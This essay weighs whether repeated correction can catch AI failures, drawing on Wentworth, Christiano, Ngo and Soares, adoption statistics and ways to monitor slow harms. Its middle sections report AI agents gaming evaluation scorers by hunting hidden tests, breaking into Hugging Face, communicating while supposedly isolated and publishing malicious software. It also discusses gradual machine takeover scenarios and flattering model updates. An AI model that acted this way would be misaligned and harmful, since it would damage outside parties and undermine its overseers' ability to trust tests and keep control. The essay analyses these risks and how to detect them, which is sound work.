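Wentworth's best-known example, from 2022, is a portable air conditioner that had 4.7 stars out of 5 on Amazon but only one hose. The machine takes air from the room, heats some of it and blows that part out of the window. Warm outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace it. With a second hose, the machine would use outdoor air to carry the heat away, and the cool air would stay in the room. None of the reviews that Wentworth read mentioned the leak.

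He concluded that major problems get fixed only when they are obvious, and that waiting doesn't make them obvious, since buyers had had years to learn and still hadn't. He argued that slower progress in AI would likewise not make alignment much easier, because the hard problems are the ones people fail to notice however long they have.

The physics came under attack at once, most carefully from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Each cubic metre of air that leaves through the hose carries out heat in proportion to the gap between exhaust and room temperature. The cubic metre that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the gap between outdoor and room temperature. So the share of the cooling that a single hose wastes is roughly

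(outdoor − room) ÷ (exhaust − room)

Christiano assumed exhaust air of about 54°C, so on a 29°C day with the room at 21°C, the waste is 8 ÷ 33, or about a quarter. He estimated 25 to 30 percent and added that reviewers at Wirecutter, a product-testing site, had found little difference between the two designs. In *Preregistration*, his post announcing an experiment, Wentworth wrote that he thought it much more likely that the official ratings were wrong and that Wirecutter had botched its test.

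He then made a second hose out of cardboard and hung thermometers around his room. He predicted that the second hose would increase the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50 percent. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022), it increased the gap by 10 percent with the fan on low and 19 percent on high.

But even with the machine off, the room was 7.3°C cooler than outdoors, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool, so the air conditioner did not cause most of the temperature gap Wentworth measured. Relative to the room's temperature with the machine off, one hose cooled it by 1.4°C and two hoses by 2.8°C. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he chose it after seeing the data. The exhaust air was also only about 37°C, and with that figure Christiano's formula gives a waste of about 60 percent.

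Christiano later raised his estimate from 25–30 percent to about 40 percent. The cooler exhaust roughly doubled it. Another commenter pointed out that a house leaks less air outward when a machine is sucking air in, which halved it, and humidity raised it by half. Wentworth endorsed the summary.

Some readers drew the opposite lesson from the experiment. One noted that the single-hose air conditioner had cooled the room to about 19°C on a 30°C day, which is all a buyer wants. Shops sell both designs, and some people may sensibly prefer the one that is cheaper and easier to set up. Wentworth answered that a second hose adds at most $20 to the cost of a $300 to $500 machine.

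The case shows that about a hundred reviewers can miss a flaw that wastes around 40 percent of a machine's cooling, though it is weak evidence that the market fails buyers badly. Each reviewer owned one machine and had nothing to compare it with. Two well-informed people who did compare machines still needed an experiment and a long argument to agree on the size of the effect.

This case is also evidence against Wentworth's general rule, or at least for a different one. The US Department of Energy knew about the leak and included it in its efficiency rating. By Wentworth's own account, though, 80 percent of the rating's weight went to conditions in which the air outdoors is only 1.6°C warmer than indoors, so the rating showed buyers little of the leak's effect.

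### Can correction wear out?

Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that correction could become weaker over time. The first of his two scenarios is gradual, with no sudden break. He thinks failure probably won't come from a malicious system taking its makers by surprise.

In Christiano's example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob find out whether Alice would be good for the kind of society he wants can't do this, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning makes people far better at the first kind of task. Christiano argues that as it spreads, easily measured goals will win out over the goals they stand in for. Police forces, for example, will reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them.

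In Christiano's scenario, which Wentworth quotes at length, people will at first notice this, improve the proxies and forbid the worst abuses, much as they do now. But the systems will become too complicated for anyone to repair by understanding them, so people will make repairs by trial and error too, and judge them by some other measurable result. In the end, systems that do well under the existing measures will resist reform. Christiano adds that there "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

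AI researcher Richard Ngo found the scenario implausible. He complained that the evidence for such an exceptional claim consisted of half a blog post and one follow-up. His argument ran roughly as follows:

- A system trained on short-term numbers in one field would be too limited to run a long campaign of extortion or cover-ups against human opposition. A system general enough to do that could also follow vaguer and better instructions.
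- The pressure to hand over control is weaker than Christiano supposes. Voters barely read laws, big technology companies have enormous cash reserves, and governments heavily regulate fields such as finance and health.
- People usually stop using a technology in ways that do them great harm, and a disaster on this scale would bring exceptional support for stopping it.
- Google's search engine, which the company mainly optimizes for measurable results, has still given people much better access to information.

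Ngo later added a note to his essay saying that he had apparently misread Christiano and no longer fully endorsed this part. He had taken the scenario to be about narrow systems in competition, but Christiano replied that he had never meant to limit it to narrow systems. The systems might understand perfectly well what they are doing, but people proceed by trial and error because they don't understand how the systems work and choose among them by their results.

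This cleared up the misreading, but the disagreement remained. Ngo pointed out that developers have two kinds of feedback. Some, such as ratings of individual answers, is easy enough to collect that they can use it in training. The other kind, such as a review of a system's behavior over a year, takes more time and effort, and people use it to decide whether to keep the system. He argued that a system can't have learned to game the yearly review because nobody trained it on one.

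Christiano expected the gap between the two to be smaller, because developers could train on 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans and would in any case keep looking for systems that do well in the slow reviews. He illustrated his worry to Ngo with a case in which developers train on judgments made after a week, check the results after a year, and really care about judgments made after a hundred years. He thought it quite possible that a system would generalize from a week to a year but not to a century, a concern that also applies to German foresters' yield tables.

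Chen and colleagues' hidden benchmark gives Ngo some support, since the improvements held on it for all ten failures. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence against Ngo's view. METR is independent of OpenAI, and presumably nobody had trained the model on METR's scoring, yet the model still looked for the hidden tests. A model can apparently learn a general habit of finding out how a test works and apply it to new tests.

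In the comments under his post, Christiano wrote that his median expectation is that people will solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman argued there that a half-failed state would not last, since people with fairly reliable AI would use it to reverse things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks. Christiano also said that the gradual period might look brief to an onlooker, with perhaps only a year or so before an open takeover by machines. So people might not have much time to notice even a gradual failure.

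His scenario isn't based on any measurement of whether correction is weakening, or how quickly. OpenAI's second audit of a coding benchmark offers a small indication, because human engineers found faults that the AI agents had missed. If developers came to rely on the agents alone, they would miss those faults too, and the audit would look just as thorough.

### Getting it right the first time

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further than Wentworth. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he argues that ordinary scientific progress will not make very powerful AI safe.

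One obstacle is that researchers who come to understand how a model works will probably see how to make it more capable before they see how to make it pursue the right goals. Another is that real solutions are hard to tell from false ones. Soares imagines officials who have to choose between companies. One says that its model rarely uses bad language, another that tests show its model can't yet deceive people, and a third that it has set its AIs to watch one another. None admits that nobody understands these systems well enough, and officials who don't know what is missing will find it hard to keep turning them all down.

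The third obstacle bears directly on repeated trials. A town could make Bob its mock dictator for a while to see whether he abuses his power, but he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his behavior would be weak evidence of what he would do once he commanded the army. Soares thinks that developers will likewise have to trust an untested theory the first time an AI could actually take control. He compares this with Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions everywhere people had tried it but would have failed for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

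A commenter on the essay replied that researchers can't work out how to steer a machine that doesn't yet fly. The commenter's example was the Wright brothers, who are sometimes said to have solved steering before they added power. In the commenter's account, the brothers spent years improving their gliders, found that many of the published figures were wrong and built their own database. They solved control quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on.

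Both sides can be right, because Soares's claim is about the last step. Researchers can learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems, and the first high-stakes attempt can still go wrong. When the Wright brothers tested their gliders, a crash endangered only the pilot. How much the earlier experiments help depends on how closely the last step resembles them, which nobody knows in advance. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether developers could close the gap gradually, by starting with a moderately powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and moving carefully towards one that accepts it fully. The essay doesn't offer this as a plan, and warns that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

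Failures with irreversible effects have already occurred on a smaller scale during testing. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

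METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, this was an ordinary proxy failure, except that the agents attacked another company's computers as a shortcut.

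All this was very fast by forestry standards. The onset took days, and OpenAI needed about another week to trace the cause. Unlike with GPT-4o, it had no earlier version to restore. It could stop the agents and change its procedures but could not undo the break-in, and the company that was broken into had never agreed to take part in a test.

Detection can also take longer. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The public therefore learned of some of this harm about three months after it occurred.

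### How far speed helps

Fast feedback helps most with failures that are rare, easy to recognize and reversible. Developers can run millions of tests side by side, release to a small group first and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Foresters could do none of this, so for these failures the contrast with forestry holds almost completely.

Speed helps much less with failures that people don't recognize. A company that repeats a test every hour with the same blind spot learns nothing new. It needs a different kind of check, such as a comparison group, an outside expert or a measurement not used in training. Quick training makes such checks easier to run once somebody has thought of them. For a harm like that of leaded gasoline, even the right check takes years, because the effect has to build up in people.

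Faster testing can make irreversible failures more likely. Finding rare failures takes a great many tests, and each test of a capable agent could cause an accident outside the laboratory. Suppose each large evaluation has a 0.5 percent chance of causing irreversible harm. The chance of at least one such accident in 100 evaluations is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent. A developer running one evaluation a year would take a century to reach that figure, while one running two a week would reach it within a year. Developers can reduce the risk by learning from near misses, but only if they investigate each one before starting the next test.

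## Does AI spread faster than its slow effects can be measured?

Developers can train a new model in months, but studying what years of use do to people takes years. Foresters faced a similar wait, and they had converted the whole forest before they could see the weakness of a second spruce crop. A slow effect of AI might take two years to measure instead of a century, but people take up chatbots much faster than foresters could fell and replant trees.

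### Over a billion users in less than four years

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The weekly user figures below come from the company's own announcements, as listed by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| October 2024 | 250 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
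| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Between the first date and the last, ChatGPT gained more than a million weekly users a day.

In the forestry example, exposure was the rate of conversion multiplied by the total delay. Suppose researchers had enrolled chatbot users in October 2024, followed them for two years, and reported a serious harm on the day the study ended. ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users when the study began and 1.2 billion when it ended. At least 950 million people, nearly four fifths of those using it at the end, would have started during the study. If analysis and publication had taken another six months and growth had continued at the same pace, about 240 million more would have joined.

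The comparison looks better for AI when spread is measured as a share of the whole. About 12 percent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people is 950 million, which works out to 6 percent a year. The hypothetical forest was converted at only 1 percent a year, but its foresters needed 130 years to measure the decline, and by then spruce covered everything. ChatGPT spread six times as fast, but the delay was only two years, 65 times shorter than the foresters'.

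The advantage disappears as the delay grows. A product that gained 6 percent of the population each year would reach everyone in about 17 years. Adoption will reach its limit sooner, because many people will never use a chatbot, and growth may slow before then. An effect that takes two years to detect would therefore reach a modest share of the population before it was noticed, while one that takes fifteen years would reach nearly everyone it could. A profession's gradual loss of a skill as older members retire is one of these slower effects.

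This calculation counts only new users. A change to an existing product can reach all its users at once, however short the delay. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The same mistake today, caught just as fast, could reach more than twice as many people.

According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, Google's Gemini app has about a billion users a month, and Meta reported more than a billion a month for its assistant in autumn 2025. These figures can't be added to ChatGPT's, because a monthly count includes people who used a service only once that month, and many people use more than one assistant.

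The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the figures released on 22 October, in which about 41 percent of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI, compared with 24 percent of firms with 20 to 49.

In late 2023 the share of firms using AI was between 3 and 5 percent for firms of every size, but much of the apparent rise since then comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. Evans made the same complaint about forestry, where people changed their measurement methods between one crop and the next.

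Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Their survey came out months before the Census release, so growth in AI use can't explain why its figure is so much higher than the Census one. The two surveys covered different people at different firms and probably defined use differently. Even the rate of AI's spread among firms is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two.

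The executives in the same survey used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. If a firm's productivity normally moves by 5 percent from one year to the next, its managers could not detect a gain or loss that small. Schwartz and colleagues argue that such surveys are more likely to capture executives' expectations than real changes in how people work.

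### Models that retire before the study ends

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable each language model is. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026 the leader changed 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. A four-week chatbot trial could finish within seven weeks, but a one-year study would span about seven leaders and a two-year study about fifteen.

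These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear differences. The leader is also often an expensive version that most people never use. But companies regularly replace their ordinary models too, and the pace may be rising. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

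Researchers ran a randomized trial of AI help in a biology laboratory from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By Epoch's scores, the lead changed about five times between the trial's start and its publication, first on 7 August, when GPT-5 appeared while the trial was still running. From then until early February, the top score rose from 150 points to almost 156. The study was quick by medical standards, but the models it tested had fallen behind by the time it was published.

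A finding that AI has no effect on what people can do goes out of date sooner than a finding that it has one. If a trial finds that an older model helped beginners with laboratory work, a more capable model will probably help at least as much, unless its developer has trained it to refuse. If the trial finds that the older model did not help beginners, the next model may still help them.

Some results depend less on how capable the model is than on how people use it. The Turkish students did worse in their maths exam only if their chatbot gave them the answers on request. A newer chatbot that still does this should do the same damage, and perhaps more, since students would have less reason to check the answers. But a developer can add or remove flattery in one update, so a measurement of one version's flattery may be worthless a month later.

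Habits can outlast the model that started them. Someone who has stopped asking friends for advice doesn't start again just because the company releases a new version. The long-standing ChatGPT users who gained more from two weeks without AI must have used several models over the years. Researchers can measure this kind of effect by randomly assigning people access to an up-to-date chatbot for two years, whichever models it runs on in that time. They couldn't tell which model caused any harm, but they don't need to know that to advise people whether to use the chatbot.

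Researchers could also test several generations of model in one trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people lose 4 points on a skills test after a month with a model that scores 140 on Epoch's index, 5 points with one that scores 150 and 6 with one that scores 160. A straight line would predict a loss of 7 points for a model at 170, which doesn't exist yet. If the loss were 5 points with all three, the finding would probably apply to the next model too.

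This shortcut has the same weakness as the foresters' comparison of stands of different ages. Models from different years differ in more than capability, for example in their tone and what they refuse, so a trend fitted to three of them could be misleading.

### When almost everyone is a user

Researchers can detect a slow effect only by comparing people who were exposed to its cause with people who were not. In the forestry example, the last mixed wood disappeared the year the first second-crop spruce was planted, so foresters had nothing to compare the spruce with. Researchers studying AI could lose their comparison group in a similar way.

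As AI spreads, its effects become harder to measure, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose researchers survey 2,000 people to compare AI users with non-users. If half of them use AI, the survey has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. If 95 percent use it, only 100 non-users are left, and the smallest difference the survey can reliably detect is 0.29 standard deviations. The researchers would need to survey about 10,500 people to restore the original precision.

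When 95 percent of a university's students use a chatbot, the remaining students may be unusually principled, poor, old or bad with computers, and any of those traits could explain a difference in grades or friendships between users and non-users. A larger survey doesn't solve this problem, which is smaller when only half the students use a chatbot because the non-users then include people of every kind.

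As AI spreads, non-users also become exposed to it. They read emails that colleagues wrote with AI, take exams that teachers set with it and work on software it helped write. Comparing users with non-users can't show effects that reach both groups, such as a general change in how people write.

Even if everyone used AI, researchers could still take it away from some people at random, as the two-week blocking trial did. But that would measure the effect of stopping, and people who stop may already have lost skills or friends, so it would not show how they would have fared without AI. Similarly, planting beech on ground that has carried spruce for a century would not show how beech would have grown there without the spruce.

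The Census figures suggest that American firms have not reached that point. Most firms in every size group that Willison's chart labels still report no recent use, so researchers could match users with similar non-users and record how well both perform without AI. Some employees at firms that report no use will be using chatbots on their own phones, which makes the comparison less accurate. But a record of unaided performance made now would still be useful after all firms had adopted AI, like the Polish centres' records of unaided colonoscopies.

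### Which warnings could come sooner

Several measures could shorten the wait, though they suit different kinds of harm. Their status is as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Harm it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside laboratories | Under way at Anthropic, beginning at OpenAI | Dangerous behavior by models, before or soon after release |
| Incident reporting under the EU AI Act | Required of developers of the most capable general models | Serious harm that people can trace to a system |
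| Monitoring live systems for drift | Practised by some companies, with few published results | Changes in a system's output over weeks |
| Staged release by region | Practised, but apparently not as an experiment | Effects on users within weeks or months |
| Groups kept unexposed | Common on social platforms, with no known published case for a chatbot | Combined effect of many updates over a year or more |
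| Cohorts followed over years | Surveys of up to a year, longer ones mostly proposals | Slow changes in skills, habits and relationships |

Outside evaluators have made the most visible progress. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team has six people, with desks, company computers and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can redact material in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

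METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation that must have begun before the October announcement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had unusual access, but its review appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, according to The Indian Express.

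Outsiders also have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts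 no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman pledged in September. Judging by the terms Transluce describes, Mowshowitz is right, because Altman pledged access like an employee's and the assessors don't have it.

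There is a good case for putting evaluators inside a laboratory. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, too late to catch the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. At OpenAI, METR will look through the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehavior that existing tests missed, which could reveal failures nobody had thought to look for.

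These evaluations are much less likely to find slow effects on users. Clubic lists customer data among the few things that METR's team at Anthropic can't see, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The evaluators may learn a great deal about how a model behaves, but they can't learn how customers are affected by a year of using it.

Incident reporting covers what happens outside the laboratory, but only distinct events. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a similar duty for systems in high-risk uses starts later. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Someone has to notice each event and connect it to the AI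 system before it can be reported.

This suits harms like the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the plaintiff's count is even roughly right, regulators with a full set of reports could look for patterns that no single case reveals.

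Slow harm produces few reports. Suppose chatbot use raised the yearly rate of severe depression from 100 people in 10,000 to 105. Among a billion users that would be 500,000 extra cases, but they would look like all the others, and no doctor could tell which ones the chatbot had caused. Reports also give the number of reported cases but not the number of people exposed, so even a rising count might mean only that more people had started using AI.

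### Watching a system that is already running

A company can look for slow change in its own system by recording the system's output. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a recommendation system whose standard accuracy scores stayed good while it showed people more and more of the same thing. The team confirmed the problem only when it measured the variety of the output, one to two weeks after the problem began.

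One measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each kind of item, and the sum runs over all the kinds. A feed split equally among four kinds has an entropy of 2 bits. If one kind grows to 85 percent and the others shrink to 5 percent each, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits. If people click on the four kinds about equally often, the average click rate might not change, so a team that watched only clicks would miss the shift.

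Pandey's closest parallel to the spruce is a ranking system that the company optimized for clicks. Clicks rose and every routine measure looked fine, but the quality of people's visits, their trust and their return rate slowly declined. The company took several weeks to notice. By Pandey's account, other teams were responsible for the slow signals and sampled them less often.

Pandey, an independent researcher, does not name the systems or publish their data, and rates the paper's proposed monitoring framework as able to detect all seven failures the paper lists. The delays are plausible but best read as one engineer's recollections. They also concern products that people use every day, where a decline in return visits shows up fast.

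Slow drift is easier to detect against a fixed baseline than against the previous measurement. Suppose a chatbot's tendency to agree with users rises by 0.2 points a week, and the weekly measurement varies by about 1 point by chance. A monitor that compares each week with the week before will almost never detect the rise, because the weekly change is much smaller than the noise. A monitor that compares each week with a fixed record from the release date, and raises an alarm at 3 points, should detect it after about 15 weeks. Foresters got the same benefit from permanent plots, which let them compare a stand with its own earlier measurements.

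Monitoring of this kind can detect a change in the system, but the system may stay the same while its users change. A chatbot that gives a student equally good essays every week for three years would show no drift, whatever happened to the student's own writing.

### Comparisons that take in the users

Companies already release products in some places before others, which gives researchers a temporary comparison group. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that watch a person's email and calendar and act without being asked. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that people in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland did not get access until around the start of December.

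Researchers could compare the change in the early regions with the change in the late ones. Suppose workers in an early region asked colleagues for help 10 times a week before the release and 7 times a week two months later, while workers in a late region went from 9 to 8. Requests fell by 3 in the early region and by 1 in the late one, so the estimated effect of the agents is a fall of 2 a week. The estimate is right only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful for, say, America and Switzerland between September and December. The assumption would be far safer if a company chose the early regions at random from similar cities or countries.

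Nothing suggests that OpenAI staggered the release for this purpose, and it has published no such comparison. Two months would also be too short to show most of the effects that worry people. The delay would have to last a year or two to reveal a loss of skill, and a company would lose revenue in the late regions throughout.

Keeping a holdout group unexposed within one country avoids the problem of comparing unlike regions. Social platforms have kept such groups for years, but no chatbot company seems to have published results from one. A chatbot holdout also faces a new difficulty, because people whom OpenAI keeps on an old model, or off a new feature, can open Gemini or Meta's assistant instead. If 40 percent of the holdout group did so and got the same effect there, the measured difference would be 60 percent of the true effect, and the company would need about 2.8 times as many people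 to detect it. Competing companies would have to run the holdout together to prevent this, and none has publicly proposed doing so.

Cohort studies, which follow the same people for years, come closest to measuring the slow effects. *CIRCLE*, a framework by Schwartz and colleagues, includes such studies and ends with continuous monitoring after release. In its worked example, school staff worry that teachers and pupils will defer too much to a chatbot. Evaluators turn that worry into something observable, such as how often teachers still check the chatbot's material, then test it in realistic conditions and keep tracking it. The framework is a proposal with no results so far, and Schwartz and colleagues concede that many teams may be unable to sustain the work alone.

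Researchers can detect slow effects sooner by testing newcomers separately. If one fortieth of a profession's members retire and are replaced each year, and newcomers who train with AI score 20 percent lower on unaided work, the profession's average falls by only 0.5 percent a year. Ordinary variation would hide that decline for a long time, but a test of the newcomers alone would show the full 20 percent difference in the first cohort. Foresters could have done the same by grading young second-crop spruce for height while most of the forest was still growing its first crop.

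Medicine and aviation already examine each year's newcomers before they can practise. If examiners kept one part of the exam free of AI and unchanged from year to year, they could compare people who trained before AI with people who trained after it, long after the last non-user had left the profession. But candidates would learn to prepare for that part, and their scores would gradually hide some of the loss of skill.
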